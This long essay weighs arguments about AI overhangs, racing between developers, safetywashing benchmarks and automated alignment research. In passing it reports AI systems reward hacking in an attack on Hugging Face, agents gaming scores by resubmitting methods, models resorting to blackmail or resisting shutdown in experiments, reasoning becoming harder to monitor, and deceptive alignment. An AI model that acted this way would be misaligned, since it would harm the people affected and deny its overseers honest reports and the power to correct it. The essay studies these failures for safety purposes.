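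Suppose an overhang is the only thing standing between the world and AGI. Closing it would bring AGI immediately, and all the remaining time would be lost. Now suppose instead that AGI is exactly ten years away, and that pressing a button would make five years of capability research happen at once, followed by five years with none. Research would then resume from where it would have been anyway. AGI would still arrive in ten years, but people would have five extra years to study the more advanced models, so pressing the button would be a good idea.

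These conditions are too strict as a test for every project. By the break-even formula, closing an overhang can be worthwhile even if it brings the danger somewhat closer, as long as enough valuable time is regained. Shah made a similar objection, saying that everyone in the debate accepted the loss of time but that the benefit also had to count.

The conditions still help in judging particular cases, such as chain of thought, which meets the condition about inevitability quite well. According to Christiano, people discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. He thought it had spread slowly partly because few people had access to GPT-3. He also called RLHF and chain of thought especially bad things to rely on for delay. They need no new factories or long training of people, so once someone tries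 them, the field quickly makes up the lost progress.

But chain of thought fails the other condition badly, because the prompt that used up an overhang in GPT-3 also started the line of research that led to o1. It illustrates Conjecture's point that closing an overhang is hard to distinguish from discovering a new capability.

Conjecture's doubt that large, general language models were inevitable also matters here. Conjecture thought they were among the worse approaches for safety, though better than pure reinforcement learning without language. If the field could have taken another approach, some overhangs would never have closed, and the people who closed them created a danger the world might have avoided. This is a reasonable objection to building GPT-3 in 2010, but it is much less persuasive against building a better agent tool in 2026, when every frontier company works on language models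 and many would look for the same tool. The objection could matter again if somebody found a very different and more powerful way to build AI.

### Looking for the rebound

Christiano thought that calculations on paper and the previous ten years of AI both supported him "pretty strongly", but he didn't present any data. The commenter from AI Impacts had used data to compare two simple models of how technologies improve.

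In one model, an underlying trend rises exponentially, and each new product is a random draw from around it. A spectacular product is a lucky draw that doesn't change the trend or the date of any later milestone, so *s* is 0 and all the lost time is regained. In the other model, advances arrive at random and each improves on the last by a random amount, with no underlying trend. A large advance then brings every later milestone permanently closer, so *s* is 1 and none of the lost time is regained.

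These models predict different things after a large jump. Suppose the trend doubles every year and someone releases a product four times as good as the trend predicts. If the trend model is right, the trend will take about two years to catch up, and new records should be rare until then. If advances arrive at random, a new record is as likely next month as it was in any month before the release.

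The data seemed to favour random advances, since progress didn't appear to slow down after a large one. This is only weak evidence against Christiano's view. The comment is very preliminary and unclear on the crucial point. The commenter reports no evidence that the size of an advance is independent of the time since the last one, then treats the two as independent. The commenter also thought a third model was closer to the truth, in which the field draws its advances from a limited stock, so each one leaves fewer for later. That model is much like Christiano's view, but AI Impacts didn't test it because the technologies in the data weren't slowing down. The commenter still guessed that Christiano was right.

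AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics cards made for video games. Hardware had been improving for decades while most AI researchers used little of it. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years before that. These are rougher tests, but they are good evidence that a large compute overhang can exist and that people use it up quickly once they see a reason to.

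Faster progress now gives time back only if progress slows down later, and what happened after ChatGPT's release isn't evidence that it does. From late 2022, ChatGPT gave people a reason to use up other overhangs, with more money, better prompts and new tools. If they had used up most of the easy gains, we might expect slower progress by 2026. Instead, the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling roughly every four months. Christiano could answer that investment grew enormously in the meantime, and that progress would have been even faster if the overhangs had still been there. That may be true, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

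Pauses would make a better test, since the overhang argument predicts a rebound when they end. The best-known example is the pause in nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their tests in late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Weapons designers had kept working during the pause and had new designs ready to test. An AI pause that stopped only large training runs, while chip production and research on algorithms continued, could end in a similar rebound. If it slowed those too, there would be less to catch up on. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was far too short to show either effect, and its competitors were still working.

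Limits on chips have lasted longer. The American government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on a weaker version of Nvidia's leading chip, made to comply with the rules, and its engineers worked hard to use each chip efficiently. Their methods would be even more useful on better hardware, so the restrictions may have created an overhang. But DeepSeek had plenty of other reasons to save money, and it was also learning from what American companies had already shown to be possible. A sudden leap by Chinese developers after the limits were greatly relaxed would be stronger evidence of an overhang.

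### A smaller harm or an offset?

The argument came up again in March 2026 in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, an essay by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo criticised people who apply economic reasoning too widely. One of his examples was the idea of speeding up AI now to prevent overhangs, which he attributed partly to Christiano.

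A commenter called this misleading, because Christiano had written plainly that accelerating AI is generally bad. Ngo replied with passages in which Christiano had used overhangs to defend RLHF research and more investment in agents. But Ngo accepted that readers might think Christiano wanted to speed up AI to prevent overhangs, so he changed the sentence to say that the benefits of preventing them can "largely offset" the harm of faster progress.

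The commenter still objected that passengers who offset a flight by paying for trees do two separate things, one harmful and one good. A safety researcher who speeds up AI does only one thing, and can't choose some of its consequences without the others. The commenter preferred to say that the side effects are less bad than they first look, and added that the work needs some other benefit to be worth doing.

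Suppose half the time comes back and a later year is worth 1.5 present ones. A year of acceleration then loses the equivalent of a quarter of a present year, because 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. That is much better than losing a whole year, but only something else, such as what researchers learn about safety, could make up for the remaining loss. The wording matters because someone who thinks of the returned time as an offset may forget to ask for this other benefit. The commenter went slightly too far in ruling out that returned time could be enough alone, since in this example it would be if a later year were worth more than two present ones. Christiano's estimate for 2023 was that it wasn't quite enough.

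The looser version is also convenient for companies. According to Ngo, Sam Altman used the compute overhang to justify faster progress towards AGI until it became more useful to push for more chip production. If idle computing power is the danger, making many more chips would add to it. Chip production is also the kind of progress that Christiano thought takes away more time than it first appears to.

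Ngo's wider complaint was that economists ask what is best at the margin and tend to neglect commitments. He didn't apply this to overhangs himself, but it fits the break-even formula, which treats each acceleration separately. A company or researcher that speeds up AI whenever the formula favours it will find it harder to ask others to hold back than one known for never speeding it up. As a contrast with Altman, Ngo mentioned Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk who declined to invest in Anthropic for moral reasons and so missed a return that Dai later put at about a hundredfold. Dai explained that he hadn't wanted to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, and that he cared about his reputation for thinking carefully about the future. The formula leaves out that kind of reputation, which may matter little for an unknown researcher but a good deal for the leader of a frontier company.

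### Agents whose reasoning people can read

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano also argued for favouring agents in particular, because he thought agents built from language models were an unusually safe kind of powerful AI. They work in steps that people can follow, such as writing a plan or searching for a fact, and at each step the model does roughly what a human would approve of. If such agents work well, developers can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which he thought was much less likely to be secretly pursuing aims of its own.

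He was therefore unsure whether faster progress on agents was good or bad, and tentatively guessed that it was good. He still strongly discouraged anyone from trying to improve safety by speeding up that progress, because capability researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

One commenter expected developers instead to train agents by reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks, rewarding them for the result. The commenter thought this would be the fastest way to make agents work but among the worst for safety, because the models would plan more internally and their written reasoning would become less faithful to what they were really doing. Christiano replied that models do much better when they can think in writing, that they had learned to do so almost entirely by copying human reasoning, and that training on results would make at most a marginal difference. He offered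 to bet that the gaps between a model's snap answers, its written reasoning and its use of tools would keep growing.

They were each partly right about performance. Written reasoning and tools became as important as Christiano expected. But reinforcement learning made far more than a marginal difference, as o1 showed in 2024, and became an ordinary part of building agents. Christiano had also written that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking. "As useful as people" is vague enough to argue about, but the reward hacking behind the attack on Hugging Face was certainly serious.

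The readability of the reasoning held up better, at least for a time. In a later exchange under the same post, another commenter argued that the prediction of hidden reasoning had largely failed, citing research in which models were unreliable at even two steps of reasoning without writing anything down, and larger models weren't much better. One such task is naming the capital of the country where a certain novelist was born, which requires working out the country first. The reply was that models answer many difficult questions immediately and need to write only for the hardest ones. Both could be true, in which case models will continue to write down reasoning about their most difficult tasks, which probably include the most dangerous ones, but they may not write down everything that matters, and people may not understand what they write.

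Plain written reasoning helped investigators after that attack, which supports Christiano. But nobody at OpenAI read and understood enough of it in time to prevent the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The commenter had warned about this in 2023, and it happened as companies pushed current techniques further, though one model doesn't establish a trend.

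Christiano's post suggests a safer way to use the overhang argument. He wrote that if existing language models could transform the world once people designed the right agents around them, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow down progress beyond GPT-4. Developers would then get useful work from models that people understand fairly well, without building much stronger ones too soon. Frontier companies have instead improved their agents and built stronger models at the same time.

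Researchers will also learn less from later systems if they can't follow the systems' reasoning. Christiano assumed that a year close to the danger would be worth about two earlier ones because researchers would be studying more realistic systems. If monitoring keeps getting harder, a year with today's agents could instead be worth more than a year with their successors. A developer that sped up progress now would then leave researchers worse off, even if later progress slowed enough to make up all the lost time.

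## The rebuttal that capability work teaches safety

Christiano valued later time more highly partly because he expected researchers to learn more from systems that are close to being dangerous. The same expectation can become a reason to build such systems sooner, and Conjecture objected to this step in particular. People who take it often combine three claims that need different evidence:

- Safety research is worth doing even if it speeds up capabilities as a side effect.
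- Safety researchers need access to the most capable models that exist.
- Developers should build still more capable models because of what safety researchers will learn from them.

Virologists face similar questions. They accept a small risk that a laboratory will leak a virus, and they need samples of the strains that are making people ill. Neither fact justifies breeding a more infectious strain to study it. Scientists who defend doing this have to argue that the knowledge is worth the extra danger and that existing strains couldn't have provided it.

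### The side effects of safety research

Christiano's estimate of the side effects, which came to between 1 and 10 percent of the value of the safety work, is the product of three numbers:

harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C.

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety (1 to 10 percent). B is how much their work speeds up capabilities compared with direct capability work (a tenth as much). C is how many months of safety progress would make up for capabilities arriving one month sooner (10).

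C is larger than 1 because faster capability progress leaves everyone preparing for powerful AI with less time. If safety research is a tenth of that preparation, losing a month of all preparation is ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research alone.

Suppose 10 percent of AI researchers work on safety. In a month they produce a month of safety progress and bring capabilities forward by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months, or about seven hours. Multiplying by C gives a loss equal to a tenth of a month of safety progress. With these values the work is clearly worth doing, but other values of B change the result completely.

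| Speed-up compared with direct capability work (B) | Harm if A is 1% | Harm if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% of the benefit | 10% of the benefit |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

A safety community does as much harm as good if it makes up a tenth of the field when B is 1, or only a hundredth when B is 10.

One of Christiano's corrections lowers these figures, because he thought capability research accounted for less than 30 percent of everything that brings powerful AI closer. Multiplying by 0.3 makes the harm 0.3 to 3 percent of the benefit for his own value of B, which fits his final estimate of about 1 percent. The harm would be 3 to 30 percent of the benefit for B = 1 and 30 to 300 percent for B = 10.

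Nobody has measured B, and its average could be low even if a few projects were very harmful. If 99 of 100 safety projects had no effect on capabilities and the other had a B of 10, the average would be Christiano's 0.1. RLHF is the obvious candidate for such a project, if its critics are right about how much it contributed to ChatGPT. So the estimate can justify safety research as a whole but is little help in judging a particular project, which is consistent with Christiano's view that each project needs its own argument.

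C is uncertain as well. Christiano thought it had once been much lower than 10 and would rise as more of the world began to prepare for AI, so it is probably higher now than in 2023. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worried about lost time for a different reason. He thought alignment researchers have to take many steps one after another, whereas capability researchers can divide up their work, so hiring more alignment researchers couldn't make up for a lost month. Christiano disagreed and complained that Soares had given no real evidence or argument for this.

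He also suspected that many people who worry about side effects really object that the research doesn't make AI any safer. Such research would be a waste of effort even if it had no effect on capabilities, and he thought critics should make that objection directly.

### Why researchers want to see the failures

When Christiano defended his work on RLHF, he argued that researchers learn much more about a failure once they have a model that exhibits it. He had in mind reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because this helps it pursue some other aim later. He thought existing arguments showed that deceptive alignment was plausible, but that people would have to build the systems and examine them to become 90 percent confident of it instead of 50.

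He guessed that most of the safety community's work in early 2023 was worth at most a tenth as much as work done closer to catastrophe, although he thought the average gap was smaller. His own research is an example. After RLHF, he hoped to make progress on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. He expected interesting results from a smaller version of GPT-3, and later said he had been wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

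This is good evidence that some safety research needs strong models. But it also supports what Christiano called the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, which is that he could have worked on approaches suited to smaller models while he waited for other people to build the larger ones.

Researchers who had no advanced AI models to study made less progress than they hoped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute focused on mathematical theory for years before large language models existed, and later said that its main research effort had largely failed. The problem may be very hard, so this failure doesn't show that experiments will succeed. But researchers who have seen a model cheat can at least test whether a proposed fix stops it.

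### AI systems as safety researchers

By 2026, the strongest models were useful both as subjects of safety research and as tools for doing it. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether its models could help alignment researchers as much as they were helping to build their own successors. Its agents worked on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem people will face if AI becomes smarter than they are. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the agents did better than human researchers.

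*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten familiar faults in a small model, including deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the small model on a single chip, and received a score. It could then build on its own results and those of the other four. The rules forbade copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluation rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

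In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Requiring the agents to improve several benchmarks at once seems to have mattered, because methods they optimised for only one didn't generalise.

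Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers to propose methods. Each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents found a better method than the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting new agents from the human ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

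The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' reported result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and some of those scores were high by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a direct contest, and suggest that people could refine promising methods that agents find.

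The researchers also tried a task closer to what a frontier company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same ten faults that the researchers then measured, and they didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

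All this is strong evidence that safety researchers benefit from having the best models, but much weaker evidence that they need better models than those they already have. The main experiments tested models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020, and even these small models had all ten faults. The study did need a strong model to do the research, and that model cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. But Opus 4.8 already existed, and people could have used it for many more such studies before anyone built its successor.

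A supporter of faster progress could answer that the successor will be a better safety researcher. It probably will be, but it will also be a better capability researcher, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will benefit less. Their method works because half an hour of training and a standard test are enough to judge an idea. Some dangerous faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each idea for fixing them would take far longer to test. Other faults are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them, which leaves the agents with no score to improve.

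AI systems that do research may also make mistakes that nobody notices. In 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts, a monitor caught agents cheating, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility that doesn't require cheating. Much of alignment research consists of vague questions whose answers are hard to check, and AI systems could make systematic errors on them that neither people nor other AI systems spot. The developer would then build the next model wrongly believing it was aligned. Standard benchmarks give some protection against this, but they cover only the part of the problem that people already know how to measure.

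### Building stronger models in order to learn

Christiano's value for C implies that a frontier model built for the sake of safety has to advance safety research by ten months for every month of acceleration. The requirement is lower if some of the lost time is regained later, but it is still far more than most safety projects have to achieve.

Christiano thought work with a nearly dangerous model could be worth ten times as much as work without one, but a month of such work doesn't by itself justify building the model early. Developers were going to build one eventually, so building it early moves that month to an earlier date. It adds a second month only if it lengthens the whole period before models become dangerous.

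The 2022 LessWrong post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* argued that capability work teaches safety. It used a version of the overhang argument. If people put off capability research until computers are faster and they understand the brain better, they may do it all in a rush, with little time to use what it teaches them about alignment.

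One commenter replied that the answer depends on whether more capability research now makes AGI arrive more gradually. If it doesn't, the commenter argued, speeding up capabilities is like putting every safety researcher into hibernation for some years, which is plainly worse than letting them work. The commenter thought the world already had more than enough computing power for AGI and lacked only the right algorithms, so doing the capability research early would leave hardly anything to slow the field down later.

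Another commenter compared two possible timelines. Safety researchers might have ten years, but only in the last two could they work with the kind of AI that will become AGI, or they might have just six years but work with it throughout. Suppose a year of work without that kind of AI is worth *w* years of work with it. The longer timeline is then worth 8*w* + 2 years of work with it, and the shorter one is worth 6. If *w* is a tenth, as in Christiano's guess, the longer timeline is worth 2.8 years, less than half as much as the shorter one. The two are equal when *w* is one half.

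But in this example, faster progress triples the time that researchers have with the right kind of AI. If it only removed four years from the start, they would have four years without that AI and two with it, worth 4*w* + 2. That is less than the original 8*w* + 2 for any positive *w*, so the acceleration would do harm.

The argument that capability work teaches safety was much stronger before there was anything relevant to study. By late 2026, researchers had been able to study capable language models for several years. If AGI will descend from these models, reaching it a year sooner now takes away a year of useful study. If AGI will be quite different, pushing language models to their limit may not teach researchers much about it.

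Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Soares make a similar point in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They list behaviour that nobody can fully explain, including the threats that Bing's chatbot made in 2023 and experiments in which models resorted to blackmail or resisted being shut down. They think existing models give researchers enough to study for decades, so any executive who really did build AI to study alignment "can stop pushing."

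They then infer that those who kept pushing never had alignment as their only reason. That is surely true of companies with products to sell, but it doesn't settle whether researchers learn anything useful from their models. An executive could also sincerely believe that researchers will learn more from the next model than from another year with the current one.

The amount of AI behaviour that remains unexplained doesn't prove that belief wrong. Someone who fully understood Bing's chatbot in 2023 still might not have foreseen how hundreds of agents would behave when they could message each other. Yudkowsky and Soares may not mind this, because they think the method of growing AI systems that nobody understands is a dead end for safety and recommend abandoning it. For someone who expects today's methods to continue, it matters a good deal which discoveries will carry over to later models.

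Their reply is more convincing about what to do next. Part of the backlog exists because companies keep model weights secret, so outsiders can't examine the models. Giving researchers access to the weights and funding more researchers would produce new knowledge without making anything more dangerous. A company that has done little of this can't easily claim that safety research needs a stronger model to make progress.

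### Whether safety scores rise with capability

If stronger models were generally safer, a company might say that its capability work was improving safety directly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a correlation that runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

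| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that helps with weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also concluded that safety researchers should leave alone the faults that disappear as models get stronger and work on those that remain or get worse.

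The last row of the table is almost true by definition, since a model with more knowledge will also have more dangerous knowledge. The result for echoing users' opinions is more interesting because it concerns how models behave. *Safetywashing* cautiously suggests that tests of moral knowledge tend to track capability but tests of behaviour may not.

Some later work fits this. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model believes, then testing whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

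The results for agents are less clear. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, put 21 models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but this weakened to −0.16 when the researchers extended the test to about 40 models. On another benchmark, in which a model judges whether an agent's actions were safe, scores on a standard knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with one measure of accuracy but only 0.16 with the share of safe cases that the model recognised as safe.

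Wang and colleagues also found that a program could do quite well on that benchmark without any judgment at all. Its official score combines two fractions, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct and the share of unsafe cases that the model catches. About 52.7 percent of the cases are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" is therefore right 52.7 percent of the time and catches every unsafe case, for a score of

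2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some extent.

Benchmark names can mislead as well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests supposedly on the same subject often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, matched the results of reasoning tests better than those of other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had warned about a version of BBQ for much the same reason two years earlier, yet BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model.

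So the evidence doesn't show that capability generally makes models safer, or that it always makes them less safe. Comparing different models also can't show why one is safer, because companies change the size, the data and the safety training at the same time. The automated researchers' experiments are better evidence of progress in this respect, because the researchers compared the same model before and after each method and rejected methods that damaged its abilities. Companies could report their results in the same way to show what they have learned about safety.

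### Measuring an ability and selling it

Eliciting a model's full abilities takes much the same prompts, tools and fine-tuning whether the purpose is to measure them or to build a product. Suppose a model can break into 20 percent of a set of test computers when someone just asks it to, and 60 percent when it has better tools. An evaluator who only asks will greatly underestimate how dangerous the model is, and an attacker may well find the tools. A safety team therefore has good reason to look for them too.

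Conjecture could reply that the team has just discovered a new capability, since Conjecture saw no clear line between discovering capabilities and closing an overhang. But the effect depends heavily on what the team does next. The team needs the result only once, and it can tell the people who decide on a release without publishing the method. A product team has to make the ability cheap and reliable for many customers, and if it succeeds, it attracts investors and shows competitors what is possible. A commenter on the 2022 post similarly argued that capability research adds much less to what others can use to build AGI if it stays private, and Conjecture's own opening premise was about "public progress".

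Keeping test results private achieves less inside a frontier company, because the people who build the next model may work closely with the safety team. If the safety team finds a method while testing a model and that method appears in a product six months later, the test has sped up capabilities, whatever its purpose. An independent evaluator with nothing to sell can avoid this more easily. Testing can also do direct harm, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face, so even a well-intentioned evaluator needs to contain the model properly.

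None of this requires a larger model, so the need for measurement can justify a lot of work on today's models without justifying work on their successors.

### When the lesson arrives in time

Building a stronger model for the sake of safety makes sense if developers learn something from it that they couldn't learn from existing models, if the lesson also holds for its successor, and if they apply the lesson before building that successor.

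Some findings do seem to need strong models. Weaker agents probably couldn't have organised anything like the July attack. *Alignment Science Blog* also describes experiments where teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Researchers could hardly have learned this from models too weak to work in teams. But small models already had the ten faults that the automated researchers treated.

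The evidence on whether lessons carry over is encouraging but limited. A model 4.7 times larger is a modest step, since GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Sonnet 5 was only 2 points behind the model it helped to align, while about 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8. Ordinary development doesn't reliably preserve good behaviour, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra turned out less honest than its predecessor.

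Speed causes the most trouble when developers start new models before they can apply what they learned from the last one. Suppose a developer needs six months to notice a fault, understand it and change its training methods. If it starts a new model every four months, the next model will have the same fault, and the fix will have to wait for the one after that. If it starts one every eight months, it can fix the fault before starting the next model. The researchers do the same work in both cases, but on the faster schedule the developer builds an extra model with the same fault.

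The six months may also get longer. If the worst faults appear only after agents have worked for days, as Chen and colleagues fear, researchers will need more time to find and fix each one, while AI helps companies produce new models more quickly. A developer that builds models to learn from them then has to apply the lessons of the last model before building the next, so it can't go as fast as possible.

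## The rebuttal that delay cedes ground to less careful developers

A developer that stops to apply the lessons of its last model may lose its place to one that doesn't. The blogger Scott Alexander put this worry first in a list of objections, which Grace summarised and tried to answer. In his version, safety advocates who slow AI down will mostly slow the United States and the friendliest, most careful companies, so reckless companies will reach advanced AI first.

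For this to justify a careful company in going as fast as it can, four things have to be true:

- Less careful rivals are close behind it.
- They really are less careful, in ways that affect the risk of catastrophe.
- The company will use its position at the front to make AI safer.
- Its speed doesn't make its rivals faster too.

A company with no close rival can slow down and stay ahead. If its rivals are just as careful, the world loses little when one of them wins. If the company never uses its lead for safety, hurrying does nothing to make AI safer. And if its pace makes everyone else speed up, it may bring the danger sooner without extending its lead.

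### Why careful teams cut corners

A race can make developers dangerous even if they aren't careless by nature. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race changes the behaviour of teams that would all prefer to avoid a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, which ends the race. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

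A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

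se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. Safety rises with μ, because skill then matters more in the race and a team gains less by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ is 1. At that value, dropping all precautions gives a team as much advantage as the strongest possible team has over the weakest.

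| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder to build.

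The last column is probably closest to AI in 2026, since public rankings show roughly where each company stands. In that case the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead, Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its own safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. These values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose before the second team would gain by undercutting it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, because the second team would rather lose to a fairly safe leader than win with a very dangerous AI.

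This supports part of the rebuttal, because a bigger lead makes the winner safer. But no team in the model is inherently more careful than the others, and even a team with good intentions takes fewer precautions when a rival is close. Adding a team also increases the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows them all. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, an extra team can reduce the danger by making a weak, desperate team less likely to win. So founding a new company to win the race safely may make the race more dangerous.

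The model leaves out a lot, including governments and any way for a team to withdraw. Safety is a single number that each team chooses. Capability is fixed from the start, so no team can speed up by copying another.

### What a six-month lead can buy

Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless one, and its next model might be dangerous. If it spends four months on safety work before building the model, it still finishes two months before its rival. It can delay for six months at most before the careless company overtakes it. If it doesn't delay, it builds a potentially dangerous model six months before its rival would have, with no extra safety work. The lead improves safety only if the company uses it for safety work. Each delay also shrinks the lead, so spending two months on each of the next three models would leave no time for the fourth.

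People who argue for speed usually say that a company needs to create such a lead first. Suppose both companies are on course to reach the dangerous level in 24 months. The careful one speeds up, gets close to that level in 18 months, and spends the next six on safety. AI still reaches the dangerous level in 24 months, but the first model to do so is safer.

If the rival learns from the careful company and arrives in 21 months, the careful company has only three months to spend on safety, and everyone else preparing for powerful AI has lost three months. If the rival copies well enough to arrive in 18 months, the careful company has brought the danger six months closer and gained no extra time for safety.

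Even winning the race may not be enough. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the first AI ends the race, but a real company that builds a safe system doesn't stop a rival from building an unsafe one a few months later. The first company also has to use its lead to protect people from the rival's system.

Cybersecurity offers an example of how it might do this. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both closed frontier models, which people can use only through their developers, and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the gap between the two as preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed models can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can download similarly capable ones.

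This works only if the right defenders have access. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack*, a few hundred approved organisations could use the most cyber-capable American models, and nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Patching software also doesn't protect against a misaligned system that far exceeds human ability.

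### How close the rivals are

The leading companies are very close together. GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next longest stay, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A company's real lead could be longer, because some of those changes may be a company overtaking its own model, and the index leaves out unreleased models. But safety work might need much more time than that median. In Gan's scenario, researchers needed at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power, more than ten times the median stay.

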